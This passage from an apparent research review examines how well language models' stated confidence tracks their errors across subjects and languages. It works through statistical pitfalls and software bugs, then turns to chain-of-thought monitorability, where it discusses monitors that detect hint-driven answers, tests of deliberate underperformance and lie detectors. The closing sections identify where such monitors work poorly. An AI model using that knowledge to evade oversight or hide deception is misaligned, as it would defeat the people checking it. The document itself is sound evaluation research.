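Cacioli also compared domains in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, using token probabilities instead of stated confidence. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 5,000 trivia questions in their own words. About three quarters of the questions fell into four domains: history and politics, arts and literature, geography, and science and technology. In the current version, from July 2026, science and technology is the weakest domain for all four models, which fits the low position of natural science in the Atlas.

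The first version gave a more mixed picture. It used the M-ratio, which compares the information in a model's confidence with the information in the underlying evidence:

| Domain | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B (base) | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Gemma-2-9B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and politics | 0.962 | 0.894 | 0.805 | 1.210 |
| Arts and literature | 1.130 | 1.052 | 0.677 | 1.206 |
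| Geography | 1.198 | 1.190 | 0.812 | 1.508 |
| Science and technology | 0.788 | 1.202 | 1.068 | 0.805 |

By this measure, science and technology was the weakest domain for two models and the strongest for the other two. The differences were also uncertain. Cacioli had planned to count efficiency as domain-specific if at least two models showed a significant difference between domains. Only Mistral showed one, between arts and science.

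Cacioli has since dropped the M-ratio as invalid for open-ended questions and replaced it with an information-theoretic measure, meta-I₂ʳ. The M-ratio comes from experiments in which a person chooses between two fixed alternatives, and free-form trivia questions don't have these. Mistral's overall ratio of 0.852 has the same problem. The reversal for two of the four models shows how much a ranking of domains can depend on the measure. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) states that if efficiency varies significantly between tasks, conclusions from a single task are difficult or impossible to generalise.

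### Languages

Translated tests make it possible to change the language while keeping the questions the same. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues tested eight open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on two human-translated tests. One was a version of MMLU in 15 languages, and the other, Belebele, measures reading comprehension in 122 language variants. For confidence they used the probability that the model assigned to the option it chose. The results on the translated MMLU were:

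| Model | ECE, English | ECE, other languages | AUROC, English | AUROC, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.046 | 0.231 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek | 0.091 | 0.262 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Mistral | 0.239 | 0.342 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Phi | 0.205 | 0.271 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Aya | 0.207 | 0.268 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.158 | 0.212 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 | 0.121 | 0.137 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Olmo 3 | 0.287 | 0.272 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

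Discrimination was worse outside English in all eight models, by 0.06 to 0.16. Calibration was worse in seven, and the exception, Olmo 3, was poorly calibrated in English too. Llama 3 tended to be underconfident outside English, while Aya, a multilingual model, was overconfident in every language, including English. Lowering every confidence score would therefore improve Aya's calibration but make Llama 3 more underconfident outside English.

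The averages for "other languages" combine very different results. Llama 3 had an AUROC of about 0.71 in French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese, but 0.58 in Yoruba and 0.51 in Chinese. The Chinese result may be weak evidence about self-monitoring, because the model's accuracy there was 23%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. In Yoruba, ECE is again misleading. Llama 3's ECE was 0.082, its best outside English, although its confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. The ECE was low because the model's confidence was low and roughly matched its accuracy of 27%, which is close to guessing.

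Accuracy is harder to rule out as an explanation here than in the Atlas. Llama 3 got 61% of the questions right in English and 41% on average in the other languages, and its AUROC tended to be lower where its accuracy was lower. Some of the AUROC gap may come from a poor understanding of the questions rather than a separate failure of self-assessment. Either way, users of these languages get more errors, and the model's confidence is less useful for spotting them.

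These results come from token probabilities, but stated confidence shows the same pattern. When Zhou and colleagues asked Llama 3 to rate its own confidence on open-ended questions, its ECE was 0.269 in English and 0.411 in other languages. On mathematical word problems, the figures were 0.128 and 0.238. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) studied seven languages in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* and found that calibration was better in English than in the others, whichever way they measured confidence. Of the four methods they compared on multiple-choice questions, calibration was worst when they asked the model for a number and best when they used its token probabilities.

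### Questions on which models disagree

A breakdown by subject or language can miss a group of questions, spread across all of them, on which a model's self-monitoring fails. Moran and Whiting found such a case in May 2026, in a study of 20 models on six benchmarks. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, professional and academic subjects, contract law, two levels of competition mathematics, and scientific programming. Before each attempt, the model had to answer yes or no when asked whether it could succeed without some form of help, such as the reference passage, the answer options or a worked solution.

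Moran and Whiting gave each question two scores, one for how well the models as a group performed on it and one for how confident the group was. Both scores gave more weight to models that followed the common pattern. They then correlated the two scores across questions, first on the whole benchmark and then on contested questions only. A question was contested if between 10% and 90% of the models answered it correctly and between 10% and 90% said they could.

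| Benchmark | Correlation, all questions | Correlation, contested questions |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (general knowledge) | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| MathBench (competition mathematics) | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| LegalBench (contract law) | 0.04 | −0.03 |

On SQuAD, the share of variation in performance explained by confidence falls from 35% to 5%. The correlation held nearly steady in only one case, falling from 0.36 to 0.34 when the researchers told a model that it had solved a MathBench problem with a worked solution in view and asked whether it could have solved it without one.

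Part of the collapse is statistical, because removing the easiest and hardest cases weakens a correlation in almost any data, just as height predicts basketball ability less well among professional players than in the whole population. Moran and Whiting have two further results that don't depend on this comparison. In the first, they took pairs of models and tested whether the one that said it could answer a question did better on it than the one that said it couldn't. The rank correlation was tiny, at 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on Omni-MATH, and it disappeared when they compared only models of similar accuracy. MathBench was again an exception, but the correlation there came from pairs of one reasoning model and one ordinary model. The reasoning models had often begun to solve the problem when asked whether they could, and then reported the outcome.

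The second result is about how much we can learn about a particular model from its own judgment. Moran and Whiting asked GPT-4o the same yes-or-no question 20 times for each MathBench problem and used its share of yes answers to predict whether it would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.630. The average judgment of all the models, each asked once, predicted GPT-4o's success better, with an AUROC of 0.742. On SQuAD the figures were closer, at 0.731 for GPT-4o's own answers and 0.751 for the average judgment. GPT-4o's self-assessment was therefore better on general knowledge than on mathematics, but in both subjects the average judgment predicted its success at least as well as its own answers did.

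This matters for escalation because a model's own judgment would be most useful on contested questions, which only some models answer correctly. If every model can answer a question, no one needs to escalate it, and if none can, a general estimate of difficulty is enough. On a contested question, the user needs to know whether this particular model will be right. Contested questions occur in law, mathematics and general knowledge, so a table of results by subject would not separate them from other questions. A developer can identify them only by running several models on the same test. The finding applies most directly to yes-or-no judgments made before an attempt. A rating from 0 to 100 given after the answer, like those in the Atlas, could be more informative about the individual model.

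### Evidence for a general ability

However, some evidence suggests that self-monitoring is a general ability. *MEDLEY-BENCH* (Abtahi, Karbalaie and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 models on 130 cases in medical diagnosis, system troubleshooting, code review, software architecture and statistical reasoning. Models ranked similarly across domains, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.92. Software architecture was the most independent domain. The researchers conclude that the benchmark measures a general metacognitive capacity rather than knowledge of particular domains.

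The benchmark scores how well a model revises its beliefs. The model first analyses a case alone, then reviews its analysis with a checklist, and then revises it again after reading the views of eight other AI systems and a summary of their consensus. It gains points for changing its confidence most on the claims where the other systems disagree, for resisting a wrong consensus, and for arguing well. Abtahi and colleagues acknowledge that 100 of the 130 cases have no single right answer, so nobody can use those cases to check whether confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

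A comparison with the Atlas suggests that the two benchmarks measure different things. Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 3 12B ranked second and sixth of 35 models in Abtahi and colleagues' benchmark, but their overall AUROCs in Cacioli's data were 0.565 and 0.505, among the lowest of all. Gemma 4 31B ranked only 21st in Abtahi and colleagues' benchmark but had an AUROC of 0.771 in Cacioli's data. The high correlations between domains may also partly reflect writing skill. Ten of the measures in Abtahi and colleagues' benchmark are ratings by AI judges, and a single factor, which the paper calls a general articulation factor, accounted for 80% of the differences between models on those measures.

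Even if both benchmarks measured the same ability, models could rank the same in every domain and still fail in one. Suppose three models have AUROCs of 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 in law, and 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50 in physics. The rank correlation is 1, yet every model is worse in physics, and the third model's confidence there is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. A correlation between domains depends on how the models compare with one another, so a drop they all share doesn't lower it. In the Atlas, AUROC on applied questions and AUROC on science questions have a correlation of about 0.58 across Cacioli's 33 models, but the average is 0.09 lower in science. A high rank correlation is therefore useful for choosing between models, but it doesn't show that the chosen model's confidence is usable in every domain.

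Research on people suggests that calibration may carry over from one subject to another, while discrimination may not. Dentakos, Saoud and colleagues (2019), in *Does domain matter?*, tested people on general knowledge, financial calculation, probability and recognizing emotions. People who resisted overconfidence on one task tended to do so on the others, but discrimination on one task did not predict discrimination on another. Moran and Whiting found something similar to the overconfidence result in language models. A model that said yes more readily than others on one test tended to do so on the next, with a typical correlation of about 0.5.

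### Possible causes

No one has established why confidence works better in some domains than in others. Cacioli suggests that a professional question often depends on a specific piece of knowledge that the model either retrieves or doesn't, which may leave a clear trace inside the model, while a formal problem allows plausible intermediate steps that lead to a wrong answer. This remains a hypothesis because the Atlas contains no data on the models' internal states, and its results fit the idea only partly. If retrieval were the main cause, confidence should also work especially well on factual recall. That domain came second, at 0.703, but its lead over formal reasoning was not significant after correction. The prompt may also have contributed because it didn't ask for any working, and a model that tries a problem before judging itself has more information to use, as the reasoning models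 on MathBench showed.

Another experiment gives little support to a simple division between facts and reasoning, and its results are the opposite of what the retrieval hypothesis predicts. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* describes a game in which a model can answer a question itself or hand it to a teammate whose record it has seen. A model with a useful sense of its own limits should hand over the questions it would get wrong to raise the team's score. Eight of 11 models did better than chance on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of difficult reasoning questions, but only two did on SimpleQA, which asks for short factual answers.

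The two tests also differ in format, so the researchers rewrote each in the format of the other. Several models that had failed on factual questions succeeded when given answer options, and many did worse on the reasoning questions without them. The researchers then correlated each model's choice to answer with whether it had been right on an earlier test, a measure less sensitive to a general tendency to answer or delegate. By this measure, the four sets of questions differed less, and most models showed some signal in all of them, although no correlation exceeded 0.32. Some models that seem to lack a signal in a domain may therefore have a usable one with a badly placed threshold.

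How a model is asked for its confidence can matter as much as the question it is answering. Twenty of the 33 models in the Atlas had also taken a different test, in which they chose after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. Cacioli found no correlation between their discrimination on the two tests. DeepSeek-R1, for example, withdrew 95% of its correct answers on the keep-or-withdraw test but had an AUROC of 0.769 when it stated its confidence as a number. The tests also used different questions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the format, but it does mean that a domain result is specific to a way of asking as well as to a subject.

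The leading hypothesis for the differences between languages is uneven training data. Meta hasn't released Llama 3's exact training data, so Zhou and colleagues estimated how much of it was in each language from that language's share of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The correlation between that share and AUROC on Belebele was 0.66. They also compared Qwen2.5, whose training data covered 29 languages, with Qwen3, whose data covered 119. The gap in ECE between English and other languages was 0.055 for Qwen2.5 and 0.016 for Qwen3, but the gap in AUROC was 0.08 for Qwen2.5 and 0.09 for Qwen3. Broader training data may have brought the level of confidence closer to accuracy without making confidence any better at identifying errors. The two models also differ in other ways, including the total amount of training text, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

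Later training, which shapes how a model responds to users, may add to the problem. Zhou and colleagues measured Llama 3's confidence at each of its 32 layers. In English, calibration improved up to the last layer, but in many other languages it peaked somewhere after layer 24 and then worsened. The researchers suspect that the last layers have specialised in producing English, weakening a confidence signal that is still present a few layers earlier.

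## How can a real domain failure be told from noise?

A low AUROC in one domain can mean that the model's confidence does a poor job of separating right answers from wrong ones there. It can also come from a few unlucky errors, from picking the worst of many domains, or from a bug in the software that collects the answers. Bugs caused two of the most striking failures reported in 2026.

### Precision depends on the number of errors

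An AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, and accurate models give few wrong ones. Most models in Cacioli's Atlas answered about 250 questions per domain, but the median number of errors in a domain was only 20. Extra right answers do little to make up for this, as a standard formula by Hanley and McNeil shows. Nicholls (2014), in *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1*, gives it with one term for each kind of answer:

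$$\text{Var}(A) \approx \frac{A(1-A)^2}{(2-A)\,N_{-}} + \frac{A^2(1-A)}{(1+A)\,N_{+}}$$

Here $A$ is the AUROC, and $N_{-}$ and $N_{+}$ are the numbers of wrong and right answers. With an AUROC of 0.70, 20 wrong answers and 230 right ones, the first term is 0.0024 and the second is 0.0004, so the wrong answers account for about 87% of the variance. The standard error is the square root of the total, 0.053. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so it is 0.21 wide, close to the Atlas's median width of 0.202.

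The table applies the formula to other tests with the same AUROC:

| Right answers | Wrong answers | Standard error | Width of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 230 | 20 | 0.053 | 0.21 |
| 460 | 20 | 0.051 | 0.20 |
| 230 | 40 | 0.040 | 0.16 |
| 175 | 75 | 0.034 | 0.13 |
| 920 | 80 | 0.026 | 0.10 |

Halving the width of the interval takes 80 errors, or 1,000 questions at the same accuracy. Harder questions can improve precision with a smaller test. At 70% accuracy, 250 questions contain 75 errors and give an interval 0.13 wide, although a harder test may also measure something slightly different.

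Some simple formulas for confidence intervals use only the total number of answers, so their intervals are too narrow when the data are lopsided. Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014), in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve*, tested two such intervals in simulations. When one group was nine times as large as the other, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time typically contained it only 76% to 78% of the time. For the first row of the table, one of these formulas gives an interval 0.13 wide instead of 0.21.

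### The worst of many domains

Suppose a model's confidence is equally good in every domain, with a true AUROC of 0.70, and each domain's estimate has a standard error of 0.053. The lowest of six estimates will average about 0.63, and the lowest of 57, the number of subjects in MMLU, will average about 0.58. The highest estimate also tends to be too high, so the gap between the best and worst domains will average 0.13 among six domains and 0.24 among 57.

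Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined measures of how much a model's performance differs between groups of people. They found this inflation in all of them, and an ordinary bootstrap didn't remove it. A bootstrap draws many new samples from the observed answers, with replacement, and uses the spread of the recalculated scores to estimate uncertainty. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups that all had a true accuracy of 80%. In 1,000 runs, the 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups never included the true value of zero, because resampling kept the chance differences between the groups and added more noise to them.

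Subtracting the average sampling variance from the variance observed between groups gives a better estimate of how much the groups truly differ. In the Atlas, two models have scores that look uneven across the six domains. Claude Opus 4.6 scores between 0.704 and 0.873, with a variance of 0.0043. Its published intervals imply a sampling variance of 0.0078, so its true scores may not differ between domains at all. GPT-5.4 scores between 0.539 and 0.818, with a variance of 0.0108, of which about 0.0047 comes from sampling. The rest corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.08 between its true domain scores.

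Significance tests need a similar correction. If a researcher runs 15 independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences exist, the chance of at least one false alarm is 54%. The Holm correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. It reduces the number of significant differences between domains in the Atlas from eight to four, out of 15. For example, the lead of applied subjects over factual recall has the sixth-smallest p-value, so the correction multiplies it by ten, from 0.014 to 0.14.

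Searching every model for a weak domain means comparing 15 pairs of domains in each of 33 models, or 495 differences in all. Two gaps remain significant even after correcting for that many comparisons. GPT-5.4's applied score exceeds its formal reasoning score by 0.279, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's applied score exceeds its social and moral score by 0.255. Based on the published intervals, each gap is more than 4.6 standard errors, and its p-value stays below 0.01 when multiplied by 495.

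A real gap between two domains doesn't prove that the signal in the weaker one is absent. The lowest of several scores is probably too low, and shrinkage corrects for this by moving each estimate towards the overall mean. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, use a standard model in which an estimate keeps the weight

$$\gamma_i = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + d_i},$$

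where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the true domain scores and $d_i$ is the sampling variance of the estimate for domain $i$. The remaining weight goes to the mean, or to a value predicted from other facts about the domain. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, $\sigma^2$ is about 0.0070 and $d_i$ for social and moral questions is about 0.0017, so the estimate keeps 80% of the weight and moves from 0.503 to 0.53. GPT-5.4's score on formal reasoning moves from 0.539 to 0.58. These figures are rough because $\sigma^2$ comes from only six domains, but they make Gemini 2.0 Flash the stronger candidate for a pocket. GPT-5.4's signal on formal problems is more likely to be weak than absent.

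Shrinking estimates towards a common mean may make them only slightly more accurate. Kawano and colleagues estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 on 34 task types, using about 27 questions for each, and compared the estimates with its accuracy on all 9,324 questions. The typical error was 0.082 without shrinkage and barely lower with shrinkage towards the mean. It fell to 0.067 when they shrank each estimate towards a value predicted from how hard the questions had been for earlier models, and to 0.059 with their full method. The study concerned accuracy rather than AUROC, but if one domain really is unlike the others, shrinking any score towards their mean hides part of the failure.

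### Repeating the measurement

Split-half reliability tests whether a result repeats, without requiring new data. The researcher randomly divides the questions into two halves, calculates the scores in each, and correlates them. In the Atlas, the correlation across models was 0.868 for overall AUROC. The median correlation between halves was 0.157 for the pattern of a single model's scores across the six domains. The full data are somewhat more reliable because each half contains half the errors, but the standard adjustment for this raises the figure only to 0.27.

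The difference between domains was much steadier when averaged over all models. Cacioli split the data 50 times, and in every half the models' average score was higher on applied subjects than on formal reasoning and science combined. The size of that difference for individual models was less repeatable, with a correlation of 0.249 between halves. The Atlas is therefore good evidence about models in general but poor evidence about most individual profiles. A few large gaps, such as GPT-5.4's, can still be real even though the typical profile is mostly noise.

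Each of the Atlas's 198 cells covers one model in one domain. Some hold very little information because they contain few errors: 28 have fewer than 10, and five of those have fewer than five. When Cacioli excluded those 28 cells, applied subjects still came first and formal reasoning last. The exclusion matters more for claims about one model. Zhipu's GLM-5 had its best score in the humanities, but that score depended on three errors.

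GLM-5's first run stopped after 598 questions, and Cacioli ran the model again three months later. On the questions common to both runs, the results were:

| Domain | Errors, first run | AUROC, first run | Errors, second run | AUROC, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 4 | 0.602 | 5 | 0.639 |
| Factual recall | 8 | 0.576 | 10 | 0.702 |
| Formal reasoning | 3 | 0.609 | 5 | 0.757 |
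| Humanities and comprehension | 3 | 0.818 | 2 | 0.792 |
| Natural science | 3 | 0.555 | 4 | 0.709 |
| Social and moral | 14 | 0.790 | 12 | 0.777 |
| All questions | 35 | 0.697 | 38 | 0.759 |

In the first run, natural science seemed close to being a domain where self-monitoring fails. In the second, its score was unremarkable, even though the two runs agreed on whether an answer was right for 98.5% of the questions. One more error and some changes in stated confidence were enough to change the AUROC by 0.154. The humanities ranked first both times, but both runs used the same questions, so this doesn't show that the result would hold on others. Rerunning the same questions measures how much the model's responses vary, but not how much the scores depend on which questions were chosen.

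### Intervals that are too narrow

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 0.485 in natural science rests on only seven errors, yet its published 95% interval is very narrow, from 0.469 to 0.497. Taken at face value, that interval indicates a slightly inverted signal. Gemma 3 1B made 172 errors in natural science, but its interval is wider, from 0.479 to 0.520.

The interval is narrow because a bootstrap only resamples the answers already collected. If all seven errors got the model's top rating, as the score suggests, every resample of them is identical, and only the number of right answers below the top rating can vary. That number is five in the original data and mostly between one and ten in the resamples, which produces AUROCs from 0.470 to 0.497, almost exactly the published interval. The bootstrap does not account for the chance that the model would have stated lower confidence on an eighth error.

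The Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions, does make that allowance. For seven errors out of seven with the top rating, it runs from 65% to 100%. If ratings are either at the top or below it, the AUROC is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{(\text{share of right answers at the top}) - (\text{share of wrong answers at the top})}{2}.$$

If 97% of right answers and 65% of wrong answers were at the top confidence level, the AUROC would be 0.66. The seven errors are therefore compatible with either no signal or a modest one. Even 0.66 is below 0.794, the lower end of the model's interval on applied questions, so its confidence is probably less informative in science.

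A narrow interval can be reliable even when a model's ratings are nearly identical. Gemma 3 1B stated a confidence of exactly 100 on 96% of all questions and made 917 errors, so its overall interval of 0.487 to 0.508 rests on ample data. In *Screen Before You Interpret*, Cacioli (2026) certifies that a model keeps high confidence on nearly all its errors only if the lower end of the Wilson interval for that share exceeds 90%. This takes at least 35 errors if the model is highly confident on every one, and 139 if it is highly confident on 95% of them.

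A falsely narrow interval also keeps shrinkage from correcting a noisy estimate. Suppose the true domain scores have a standard deviation of 0.05. The science estimate keeps 98% of its weight if $d_i$ comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro's published interval, but only 25% if $d_i$ comes from Hanley and McNeil's formula with seven errors and an AUROC of 0.70.

### Failures that came from the software

None of these statistics can detect a confidence value that the model never stated. In the first version of the Atlas, the parser, the program that extracts the confidence from a response, inserted a value of 50 whenever it found none. It did so for 980 of the 1,500 answers from GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The model had an AUROC of 0.530 and a score below chance in natural science, which Cacioli presented as a distinct kind of failure. On the 518 usable answers with genuine ratings, the AUROC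 is 0.800.

A rough calculation shows how the inserted values could hide a good signal. About 65% of the answers had an inserted 50, and accuracy was nearly the same with and without it. If every genuine rating was above 50, then 12% of the pairs of a right and a wrong answer compare two genuine ratings, with an AUROC of 0.80, and 43% are ties between two inserted values. In another 23%, only the right answer has a genuine rating, so it is rated higher. In the last 23%, only the wrong answer has one, so the right answer is rated lower. The AUROC over all pairs is then 0.54, close to the 0.530 that Cacioli first reported.

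Removing the inserted values doesn't yield a reliable profile by domain. The share of missing ratings ranged from 59% in natural science to 74% in factual recall, so the remaining answers are not a random sample, and only two of the remaining formal reasoning answers are wrong. More data of the same kind would not necessarily help. In a test on rated conversations, Kawano and colleagues made responses that users had rejected twice as likely to be sampled as others. The bias persisted as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time.

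The second false finding concerned DeepSeek-R1 on the keep-or-withdraw test, which Cacioli (2026) describes in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*. After each decision, the models also had to say whether they would bet on the answer. One part of the test had 72 questions with free-text answers, and R1 declined 71 of them. The software recorded each declined question as an answer that R1 had kept and bet on, and the grader marked it wrong, which created 71 confident errors. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026), a companion paper that Cacioli has since replaced, described the results of such models as "catastrophically inverted". R1's accuracy appeared to fall to 11% on the tenth of answers in which it was most confident. With the declined questions removed, accuracy stays near 98%.

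The corrected data don't show that R1's self-monitoring works either. R1 made only six errors on the 452 multiple-choice questions in the battery. It withdrew all six, but also nearly all its right answers. When asked whether to bet, it bet on five of the six errors and on only 39% of its right answers. That points towards inversion, but six errors are too few to be sure.

Grading mistakes distort results most when real errors are rare. In the free-text part of the battery, 83 of the 168 answers marked wrong were right, often because the grader rejected a different notation for the same answer. If half of the supposed errors are right answers with the confidence typical of right answers, a true AUROC of 0.80 will be measured as about 0.65. A grader that has trouble with mathematical notation could therefore make self-monitoring appear to fail in mathematics or science while leaving the history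 score unaffected.

The scoring method can also cause a drop in accuracy. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) asked five small open models to reason before answering multiple-choice science questions, and their average accuracy fell from 80% to 14%. The scoring program checked for the answer letter only at the start of the first or last line. When the researchers searched the same responses for phrases such as "the correct answer is", accuracy was 76%.

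### Other ways of asking for confidence

A result can be repeatable but hold for only one way of asking. When Cacioli gave 20 of the Atlas models another sample of 500 MMLU questions with the same prompt, their overall AUROCs correlated at 0.88 with those in the Atlas. The correlation between the Atlas and the battery was 0.00.

The mismatch ran in both directions. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept its answer on 23 of its 24 errors in the battery, but its stated confidence in the Atlas had an AUROC of 0.765. Gemma 3 27B showed a detectable signal in the battery but had an AUROC of only 0.565 in the Atlas. Part of the mismatch may come from the different questions or from noise, since only six of the 20 models reliably received the same verdict when scored on half of the battery's questions as on all of them. Even so, a domain failure found with one kind of question may not exist when a system asks for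 confidence in another way.

Small changes in wording can matter too. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that under one phrasing of a sentiment test, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence value in only 0.2% of its responses. Across most other combinations of wording and test, at least 80% were readable. An average over all the wordings would have hidden this difference. The researchers therefore recommend reporting the share of readable values for each combination of model, dataset and prompt, and repeating any claim about confidence with a second wording. Their own main finding held when the wording changed. On MMLU-Pro, all five models overstated their accuracy whether they gave confidence as a decimal or as a percentage, although the size of the overstatement changed.

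### A wide interval does not make a domain safe

Stricter standards reduce false alarms but miss more real failures. If a model gets 242 of 250 questions right in a domain where its confidence carries no information, the 95% interval from Hanley and McNeil's formula has about an even chance of including 0.70. A developer who looked only for scores significantly below 0.70 would therefore miss the failure about half the time, and more often after correcting for tests across several domains. Claude Opus 4.6's humanities score of 0.704 rests on only eight errors, and its interval of 0.421 to 0.940 is compatible with either an excellent signal or none.

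Noise in one small domain can also obscure a difference between models. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example comparing two models on three tasks, one with few questions. The models truly differ, but the bootstrap interval for the difference in their average accuracy runs from −0.059 to 0.0097, which includes zero.

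The domains with the least data may also need the most checking. In the rated conversations that Kawano and colleagues studied, the domains with the least precise estimates also had the lowest user satisfaction. Until a domain has enough errors to judge the signal's quality, a developer should record that quality as unknown rather than as a pass.

### A checklist for a claimed pocket

1. **Read the raw responses.** Confirm that the model stated every confidence value, count missing values and refusals by domain, and regrade the answers marked wrong. With 20 errors, this takes minutes.
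2. **Count the errors.** With fewer than 10, treat a low score as a reason to collect more data. With about 20, expect an uncertainty of roughly 0.10 in either direction.
3. **Check how the interval was made.** If nearly all the errors have the same confidence, use an interval for the share of errors at that value instead of relying on a bootstrap.
4. **Account for the search.** State how many domains and models were examined, correct for that number, and give the shrunken estimate beside the original.
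5. **Test again on new questions.** Use the prompt and confidence format of the intended system, then try a second wording.
6. **State which claim the data support.** A signal can be weaker than in other domains, absent or inverted. To call it inverted, the whole interval should lie below 0.5, and there should be enough errors to trust that interval.

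## Are written reasoning and honesty tests uneven in the same way?

Written reasoning and honesty tests are also uneven, but their weak spots differ from those of stated confidence. In Cacioli's Atlas, stated confidence was weakest on formal reasoning and science. Written reasoning gives a monitor little help when a model changes an ethical judgement to agree with the user, and lie detectors do worst when a model falsely denies knowing something. The studies behind these findings used different models and tasks, so they can't show whether a model with one weakness tends to have the others.

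### Testing written reasoning with hints

In Xiong and colleagues' hint tests, the model answers the same question several times with a hint and several times without. The hint always points to a wrong answer. It might be a statement that a Stanford professor prefers option B, or what looks like code from the grading program. If the hint doesn't make the model choose the hinted answer more often, the researchers drop the question, because there is no influence to detect. For the rest, a second model reads each response and judges whether the hint affected the answer.

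The model would have given some of the hinted answers anyway, so Xiong and colleagues calculate the sensitivity in g-mean² with the capped formula described earlier. They divide the monitor's flagging rate on hinted answers, $f$, by $R = (p_1 - p_0)/p_1$, the minimum share of those answers that are due to the hint. Here $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the rates of the hinted answer with and without the hint. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, prove that this is only the highest value that the true detection rate $r$ could have. They also derive the lowest:

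$$\max\left\{0,\ \frac{f + R - 1}{R}\right\} \;\le\; r \;\le\; \min\left\{1,\ \frac{f}{R}\right\}$$

Suppose $R$ is 0.5 and the monitor flags 60% of the hinted answers. Those flags could include every answer the hint caused. They could also include every answer the model would have given anyway and only a fifth of those the hint caused. The true detection rate could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 100%, and more data of the same kind would not narrow the range.

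This matters for comparing domains because $R$ can differ between them. If only a fifth of the hinted answers in a domain are due to the hint, a monitor that flags a fifth of all responses at random gets a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.8, for a g-mean² of 0.8. A domain can therefore score well because hints have little effect there. Fu and colleagues calculate the score with both bounds, and the two results can move in opposite directions. On logic questions with a suggested answer, one form of training raised Qwen3.5-4B's upper score by 12.45 points but reduced its lower score by 6.22.

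### Monitorability by subject and difficulty

Xiong and colleagues studied whether training a model to get answers right also makes its reasoning easier to monitor. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1, on mathematics, code, science, instruction-following or a mixture. The mixture worked well. Qwen3-4B's average g-mean² peaked at 0.633 with instruction-following in the mixture and at 0.542 without it.

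Training on science alone made Qwen3-4B's reasoning slightly less monitorable on science questions and much less monitorable on code and in tests of deliberate underperformance. An average would have hidden these declines, because averaged across both models and three test domains, science training shows a peak gain in monitorability of 0.06 during its first 300 steps.

The difficulty of the training problems had an even more uneven effect. The researchers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on three sets of mathematics problems and measured g-mean² in four domains:

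| Training problems | Mathematics | Code | Science | General | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Mixed | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Hard | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Training on hard problems instead of the mixed set lowered the average score by 0.15, but it lowered the mathematics score by 0.35, almost to zero. The model rarely solved the hard problems during training, so it received few rewards to learn from, and its task performance was also worse.

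Harder questions also lowered monitorability. Scores fell as logic puzzles grew larger, and they were lower on GPQA than on the easier science questions from MMLU. Better task performance didn't reliably improve monitorability. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the two rose together in mathematics but often moved in opposite directions in other domains. For Qwen3-4B, they moved in opposite directions in mathematics and together in code.

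Despite these differences, monitorability in science, code and general questions tended to rise and fall together during training. Xiong and colleagues think a shared factor may be responsible. Mathematics followed the others less closely, perhaps because many of its questions had no answer options and came with different hints. Scores that move together can still differ, as those for code and general questions do in the table, so a good score in one domain doesn't guarantee a good score in another.

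A low score can also come from the monitor rather than the reasoning. When Xiong and colleagues used a second monitor, its scores correlated with the first monitor's at 0.98 on medical questions but only 0.62 on code. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports a much larger gap between two monitors' scores. On its length task, the open model gpt-oss-20b had a g-mean² of 0.31 with GPT-5.6 Luna as the monitor and 0.03 with the older GPT-4.1 mini. A result for a domain therefore needs to be reported with the monitor used as well as the model.

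Differences in scoring can make an average across domains meaningless. For an untrained base model, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports monitorability scores of 3.48 out of 4 on GPQA, 3.87 on MMLU-Pro and 3.63 on AIME, a mathematics competition. For MBPP, a set of programming problems, it instead reports detection recall, which was 1.4%. Rescaling all four results to run from 0 to 1 would give a respectable average of 0.69, even though the monitor missed nearly everything on the programming problems. Training raised recall on MBPP to 37.4%.

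### Monitorability by kind of behaviour

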